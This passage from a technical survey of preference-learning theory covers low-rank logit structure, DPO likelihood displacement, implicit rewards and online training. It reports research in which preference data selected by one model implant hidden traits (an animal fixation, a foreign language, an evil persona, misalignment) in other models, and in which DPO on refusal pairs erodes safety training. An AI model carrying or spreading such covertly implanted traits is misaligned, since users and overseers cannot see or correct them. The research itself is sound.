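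OLMo-7b is only just above the threshold, so a "low-rank" approximation may still need a large rank. If the power law held exactly for an infinite matrix, a rank of about 9,000 would account for half the sum of squared entries, but 90% would take a rank of about 40 trillion. Errors in the entries can affect the predicted probabilities less than these figures suggest, and the average KL divergence between the model and its low-rank approximation fell steadily as the rank increased. Shetty (2026) says in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* that about 10,000 dimensions are enough to capture most of the structure. That is small compared with the number of possible texts, but much larger than the few features in a typical worked example.

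Further findings suggest that this linear structure is more than a statistical curiosity. Linear relations between histories largely held when the researchers replaced the continuations with shuffled, nonsensical tokens, and different models shared many of the same relations. The researchers could also approximate a model's continuation of a prompt by combining its outputs on unrelated text. This combination was closer to the model's actual predictions than an earlier training checkpoint's predictions were.

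The Stanford seminar slides *Subliminal Effects* (2026) point out that a transformer's matrix need not have low rank in the worst case. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) assumes that the matrix has low rank.

### Preference data that act like an instruction

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, use this structure to predict what a model will learn from preference data. They treat a system prompt, the instruction that a developer places before a conversation, as the history. In the notation of the linear softmax policy, their hypothesis is

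log π(y|x,s) ≈ θ_s·φ(x,y),

where s is the system prompt and θ_s is its vector. (They write φ for the system prompt's vector and ψ for the features.) Each instruction thus selects a different parameter vector for the same linear policy class. Adding the instruction "you love owls" changes the log-probability of every response by (θ_s − θ_∅)·φ(x,y), where θ_∅ is the vector for no system prompt.

The prediction also assumes that fine-tuning mainly moves θ_∅ and leaves the features φ nearly unchanged, and that different models have similar features. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Shetty, Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes, states this separately from the low-rank assumption. Low rank alone implies neither condition. A fine-tuned model could have a low-rank matrix with entirely new features.

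Under these assumptions, the first DPO step moves θ_∅ in the direction of the summed feature differences between chosen and rejected responses. Each pair has some small correlation with the direction θ_s − θ_∅, even if its text has nothing to do with the instruction, and these correlations can add up. Suppose the feature differences are random unit vectors in 10,000 dimensions. A typical pair then has a correlation of about 0.01 with any given direction. If 10,000 pairs all have positive correlations with that direction, the sum of their feature differences has a correlation of about 0.62 with it, because the components in other directions mostly cancel. A model trained on pairs that correlate positively with θ_s − θ_∅ should therefore behave somewhat as if it had received the instruction, though a reader couldn't tell why from any single pair.

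To test this, Aden-Ali and colleagues started from Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset for training helpful assistants. They used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to find a subset of pairs that agreed with a chosen instruction, then trained models on that subset without the instruction. For animal preferences, they removed every example that mentioned the animal, and for foreign languages, they kept only English examples. According to Shetty, they sampled 100 answers to each of 10 general-knowledge prompts and counted how often the animal or language appeared.

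The trained models showed the predicted behaviour. Some mentioned the target animal when answering unrelated questions; one compared a large unexpected bill to an elephant in the bushes. Others replied in a language absent from the training data or took on the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also appeared in models from different families than the model used to select the data.

This transfer is the most informative result for the linear model. Tangent features depend on one network's weights, so the expansion around θ₀ gives no reason to expect data chosen with one model to have the same effect on another, whereas features shared between models would. Earlier experiments by Cloud and colleagues, in which a student model learned a trait from a teacher's number sequences, found much less transfer. According to the Stanford slides, sequences from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a student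 based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that preference data work better than ordinary example answers because their feature differences point in more varied directions.

The accompanying theorem guarantees less than the experiments show. It assumes that the selecting model is close to the reference policy and that the features stay fixed. Under these assumptions, the correlation between the log-ratio gaps after DPO and the gaps that the instruction would cause is at least a positive constant. This doesn't determine how often an owl appears in answers. The Stanford slides also leave open whether low rank is the real explanation.

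*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) tested the connection in the other direction, from data back to an instruction. The method keeps the model's weights frozen and searches for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. On number sequences generated by teacher models with a favourite animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the correct animal. With a recovered prompt, the model named that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 4% with an empty prompt and 98% with the teacher's own prompt. The method also recovered descriptions of sycophancy and misalignment from subsets of Tulu 2.5 that produced those traits in models, including when one model had selected the data and another had learned from it.

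Hu and colleagues found that some number datasets contained a recoverable trait but had no effect on a student trained in the usual way with adapters. Training only the student's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, increased the effect and sometimes produced one where there had been none. The effect therefore depends on which weights are trained as well as on the data. The kernel view would predict this, because the tangent features depend on which weights are trainable.

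The role of adapter rank is less clear. When a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned a preference for owls from selected preference pairs, it mentioned owls in its stories more often at higher ranks. The trend was the opposite for Qwen2.5-7B trained on number sequences. With 10,000 examples, it picked up the trait at low ranks but not at high ones, although 250,000 examples were enough at every rank. Both comparisons used the best learning rate at each rank, so poorly chosen learning rates do not explain the difference. The kernel account predicts that rank stops mattering once it is large enough, but does not obviously explain why the trend would reverse.

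### Three kinds of linearity

These experiments concern different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Claim | Features | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| The log-ratio is linear in the weight change | gradients at the starting weights | one per weight, often billions |
| The log-probabilities have low rank | vectors inferred from the model's outputs | perhaps 10,000 |
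| The reward or policy is linear in known features | a map that the learner has before training | d, usually much smaller than n |

A policy can be linear in its weights without having low rank. For example, the scores in the tabular class are exactly linear in the weights, but the matrix of log-probabilities can have any rank. A policy can also have low rank without being linear in its weights. If the score is ab·φ(x,y), where a and b are trainable weights and φ is a fixed feature, the matrix of scores has rank one at every setting of the weights, but doubling both weights quadruples the scores.

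Most theorems about data and exploration, such as Zhu and colleagues' bound for the reward estimate, assume that the features are known. A learner can compute tangent features before training, but there are too many for the usual bounds, and the true reward may not be linear in them. Low-rank structure gives fewer features, but the learner has to estimate them first, and they describe how the model's outputs vary rather than what people want.

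Low rank does support a linear reward in one case, when adding some instruction would turn the reference policy into the optimal policy for that reward. The log-ratio between the two policies is then linear in the shared features, and so is the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. A preference for answers in Spanish might be close to this case, but a preference for correct answers to hard mathematics questions probably isn't, because an instruction can't give a model an ability it lacks.

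## Which results fail and which survive for neural policies

Training can move a network's weights so far that the first-order expansion is no longer accurate. A theorem about linear softmax policies then applies to the network only if the proof does not need any assumption that the network violates. Five assumptions recur in these proofs.

| Assumption | Conclusion that rests on it | In a network whose features move |
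|---|---|---|
| fixed features | one covariance matrix measures what the comparisons reveal | the matrix changes during training |
| convex loss | every local minimum is a global one | the result can depend on the starting point, the optimiser and the stopping time |
| identifiable θ | more comparisons bring the weights closer to their true values | many settings of the weights give the same policy |
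| bounded probability ratios | a limit on θ limits how far any probability can move | the limit on the weights gives a much looser bound, if any |
| realisable optimum | DPO and two-stage RLHF agree on unlimited data | nobody can confirm that the network contains the optimum |

### What changes when the features move

With fixed features, a gradient step on one comparison changes another response's score in proportion to φ(x,y)·Δφ, so the direction of the effect stays the same throughout training. Pessimistic methods and SpannerSampling rely on this when they use past feature differences to decide which responses are still uncertain. Suppose instead that a network gives two responses the scores ab and ac, with trainable weights a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. A step that raises the first score increases a and b and leaves the second score at zero. If other comparisons then raise c to 0.5, the same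 kind of step raises both scores. An initial estimate of how much information each comparison provides about other responses is then out of date.

The loss is also not convex in the weights of the same network. If labellers prefer the first response to one with a score of 0, the loss log(1 + e^(−ab)) has zero gradient at a = b = 0, even though raising both weights would lower the loss. Pretrained networks don't start at such a point, but a theorem about the DPO minimiser may still describe a policy that training never reaches. Agarwal and colleagues note that stopping gradient descent early acts like a limit on the distance from the starting weights. The stopping time then effectively helps define the policy class.

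Comparisons cannot identify the weights either, however many there are, because doubling a and halving b and c changes neither score. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the error in the weights of nonlinear reward models. For such models, the earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues has a term that stays positive however large the dataset is. The new bound removes this term but assumes that the gradients of the reward gaps vary in every direction of weight space. For a reward of ab·φ, every such gradient is a multiple of (b, a), which is orthogonal to (a, −b), so the assumption fails on every dataset. It also fails whenever a network has more weights than the dataset has comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons of all pairs still determine the reward gaps, because those gaps depend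 only on the preference probabilities.

In the linear class, nearby parameter vectors are guaranteed to give every response similar probabilities. For a network, the guarantee depends on the largest gradient of the log-probability between the two weight settings, which can grow with the length of the response. Agarwal and colleagues instead assume a bound on the log-ratio gaps, but only for responses drawn from the data distribution, so the assumption doesn't limit how much probability can move to other responses.

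Realisability, the assumption that the policy class contains the optimal policy, is the hardest assumption to test. A larger network makes it more plausible, but high accuracy on the compared pairs does not establish it. If it fails, either DPO or two-stage RLHF can return the better policy, as the four-case comparison of the two methods shows.

### Likelihood displacement

In likelihood displacement, the DPO loss goes down while the chosen response becomes less likely. This can happen even with a linear softmax policy. Suppose the possible answers to a prompt are "Yes", "No" and "Never", and the policy has a single feature, the strength of the negation, with values −1, 1 and 2 for these answers. Labellers prefer "No" to "Never", so DPO lowers the weight on the feature.

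| θ/β | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

The ratio of "No" to "Never" rises at every step, as the labels require, but most of the probability goes to "Yes". In general, a small step on one comparison changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

(φ(x,y_w) − φ̄(x))·Δφ,

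where φ̄(x) is the policy's average feature vector. Here the first factor is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 and Δφ is −1, so the chosen answer loses probability from the start.

A richer class does not necessarily help. For example, adding a second feature that is 0.5 for "No" and 0 for the other answers lets some policies in the class answer "No" almost always. But gradient descent on this one comparison moves the weights only along Δφ = (−1, 0.5), and in that direction "Yes" still gains probability and "No" still loses it.

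Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same reversal in language models. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token responses, and averaged the results over ten prompts. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Some of these shifts were harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as "yes".

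Their analysis treats the hidden vectors and the output matrix as free parameters. If training updates only the hidden vector for the prompt, the model is a linear softmax policy whose features are the token vectors, as in the example. If training updates only the output matrix, a step on one comparison between single-token responses always raises the probability of the chosen token. With longer responses, however, updating the matrix can lower the probability of the chosen response if the hidden vectors along the two responses are similar. Both mechanisms therefore work with fixed features.

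To predict which pairs cause the problem, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors along each response, giving s_w for the chosen response and s_l for the rejected one, and compute

s_w·s_l − ‖s_w‖².

They call this the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They tested it by training models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, selected at five levels of the score. In every model, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more when the score was higher. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their last hidden vectors predicted the fall.

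Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to unsafe prompts from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, marked refusals as better than other answers, and trained each model with DPO on its own pairs. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so comparing them gave little information about whether to refuse. Sampling from the model's own policy helps in the theory of online training, but it did not prevent the failure here.

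Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen responses. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again with larger shares.

Neural policies make it harder to predict which responses will gain probability. With fixed features, φ(x,y)·Δφ shows whether a response will gain probability, but when the features change during training, this calculation holds only for the next step.

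### How implicit and explicit rewards generalise

DPO's implicit reward and a separate, explicit reward model can be trained from the same starting network, on the same data and with the same loss, and still rank new responses differently. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) studied this gap in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace it to how each model computes its reward. The explicit reward model applies one linear layer to the hidden vector h(x,y) of the whole response, while the implicit reward adds up log-probabilities token by token.

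The gap appears even with frozen hidden vectors and one-token responses, where both models are logistic regressions. The explicit model has features h(x,y), so two tokens with similar meanings can have similar rewards. The implicit model is the output-matrix model, in which tokens share no weights, so training on a comparison changes only the rows of the two tokens compared. The reward difference between two tokens that never appear in training stays at zero, which gives an accuracy of 50%. The explicit model can rank the same two tokens correctly if the hidden vectors separate good responses from bad ones.

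A linear softmax policy over whole responses with features h(x,y) would have the same reward gaps as the explicit model, so nonlinearity is not the cause. The linear theory's equality between DPO and reward learning holds for that policy, which is hard to sample from, but not for the token-level model that developers train.

With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. Raising one token's probability can take probability from its synonyms, so a paraphrase of a chosen response may lose reward. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer four hand-written expressions of agreement to four of disagreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original expressions perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were 100% accurate and the implicit rewards about 2%. The formula that predicts this effect assumes frozen hidden vectors, but Razin and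 colleagues trained all the weights, so their results do not show how much changes in the hidden vectors contributed.

A larger test used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. The token-level shifts for UltraFeedback were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
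|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | same content, different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | mathematics, different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did better in the third row by almost ten points, so it does not generalise worse to every kind of new data. Razin and colleagues leave open why it did better there.

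Linear softmax policies also provide evidence against a rival explanation, that an implicit reward has to learn to generate good answers in order to recognise them. If a policy's only feature is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, with weight δ, its implicit reward scores every correct answer δ higher than every incorrect one, but the probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If the reference policy is correct once in a billion attempts and δ/β = 10, the implicit reward ranks answers perfectly, but the new policy is correct only about once in 45,000 attempts.

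In one experiment, Pythia-1B had to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%, although the trained policy never generated a correct cycle. The argument concerns only ranking, so a policy trained with an explicit reward may still give better answers than one trained with DPO, and the difficulty of generation may be part of the reason.

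### Why online training does better

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, as in the four-case comparison, offline DPO and two-stage RLHF agree when the reward class matches the implicit rewards, whatever pairs the data cover. With a reference policy, they also assume that the policy class contains the unrestricted optimum. Under these conditions, the second stage of RLHF adds nothing, because the reward model only re-expresses the preferences and sampling from the policy collects no new human judgements.

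Their experiments contradict this prediction. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts and used the DPO loss in every run, so only the data differed. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the best and worst as a new pair. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

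| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| before preference training | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| online DPO from the initial model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of online over offline DPO. Better regularisation does not account for the whole gap, since all runs had the same kind of penalty. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples help by making the search easier. The advantage also did not depend on varied human comparisons, since a round of online DPO still improved on offline DPO when all the training pairs came from the initial model.

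The preferred explanation is the gap between generation and verification. If judging a summary is simpler than writing one, a network can learn a good reward from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn a good policy. The second stage then considers only policies optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches the whole policy class. This fits the earlier result that a token-level policy must represent soft values, which can be much more complicated than the reward. Taking a logarithm converts a policy into its implicit reward, but recovering a policy from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

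If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when the two tasks are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. For two-word summaries, the win rate was 21.9% with offline DPO and 23.2% after an online round, a gain of 1.3 points compared with 9.6 for ordinary summaries. In the second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the model isn't given. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and the online round 0.352. They also found that reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were about equally good at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a large network.

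These tests do not rule out other explanations:

- A reward model can hardly predict overlap with an unseen text, so any account in which online training depends on an accurate reward model also predicts the ROUGE-L result.
- The equivalence theorem does not quite describe the experiments. The reward model and the policy shared a backbone, but an explicit reward and a sum of token log-probabilities are different functions of it, as Razin and colleagues' results show.
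- The argument that new samples contain no new information assumes that the class contains the optimum. If it doesn't, new samples can help by changing which errors the loss counts most heavily.

The explanation also predicts that offline DPO would catch up given unlimited comparisons. Swamy and colleagues found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points as they varied the size of the dataset. They take this as a sign that summarisation needs far more comparisons than they had, but the result gives no evidence that the gap would close.

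Verification is not always easier than generation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test in which Qwen-2 showed no gap between the two on factual questions, and work on a "generative AI paradox" in which models generate better than they verify. Its own experiments with invented facts found a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. The explanation therefore has to be tested for each task.

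### Results that never needed linearity

Some of the theory applies unchanged to neural networks. The closed-form optimum, the cancellation of the normaliser and the formula for lost regularised reward, β KL(π ‖ π*), hold for any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy. Other results replace linearity with a different assumption, which may be just as hard to satisfy.

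Agarwal and colleagues analyse DPO and its variants for a general policy class. The error in the fitted loss is typically of order √(B d_π/n), where B bounds the loss on one comparison, d_π measures the size of the class, and n is the number of comparisons. For a finite class, d_π is the logarithm of the number of policies. A network with 8 billion 16-bit weights can represent at most 2 to the power of 128 billion policies, so d_π is at most about 89 billion. With B = 1, this version of the bound is informative only with more than about 89 billion comparisons. Training may reach only a much smaller class of policies, but nobody knows how to measure that class for a large language model. Chen and colleagues, who study nonlinear rewards, add that general bounds of this kind often include a coverage factor that cannot be computed because it depends on the unknown optimum.

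Xie and colleagues' guarantee for XPO also covers general policy classes, including policies that generate responses token by token. Cen and colleagues' bound for a similar method covers only linear contextual bandits and depends exponentially on the KL weight, but XPO's bound avoids that dependence. However, XPO has to find the exact minimum of its objective over the whole policy class in every round. A developer training a neural network can't verify that it has, because the loss can stop falling even when a better policy exists.

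The theorem about reference resets doesn't require linear features or a particular optimiser, but it does require each round's policy to stay very close to that round's target. In the earlier example with 100 rounds, the KL divergence between them could be at most about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

A developer can check part of this condition by sampling responses and testing whether β times each log-ratio equals the reward plus a constant for the prompt. Sampling misses rare responses. If the new policy produces some response once in 100 million answers and the target produces it once in a trillion, that response alone exceeds the tolerance. The theorem also depends on how often the starting policy produces an optimal response, which is unknown unless someone can recognise such a response.

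### A test for theorems about linear policies

A reader can find out how much of a linear theorem applies to a network by asking four questions.

1. Can the conclusion be stated without θ? A bound on the distance between two weight vectors means little for a network, because distant weights can give the same policy. A bound on probabilities, log-ratios or reward may still make sense.
2. Does the proof work with a general score f_θ(x,y) in place of θ·φ(x,y)? Steps that use only the cancelling normaliser do. Steps that use a fixed covariance matrix or a convex loss hold at most near the starting weights, and comparing the trained model's log-ratios with their first-order prediction shows whether training stayed there.
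3. Is the theorem a guarantee or a counterexample? A guarantee for linear policies need not extend to larger classes. A linear counterexample disproves any claim about all policy classes, because the linear class is one of them. For example, Gopalan and colleagues' three-response reversal shows that no theorem can promise an improvement from DPO in every class, but not that DPO will fail in a particular network.
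4. What observation would contradict each remaining assumption? If there is none, the theorem can suggest an explanation for what a network does but can't predict it.

Only part of the proof of Nika and colleagues' rate for DPO, d_P/(βn), carries over to neural policies. Its exact formula for the regularised reward lost by missing the optimum holds for any network, but the steps that bound the KL divergence through the error in θ need fixed features. For a neural policy, the proof therefore doesn't show how fast this loss shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.
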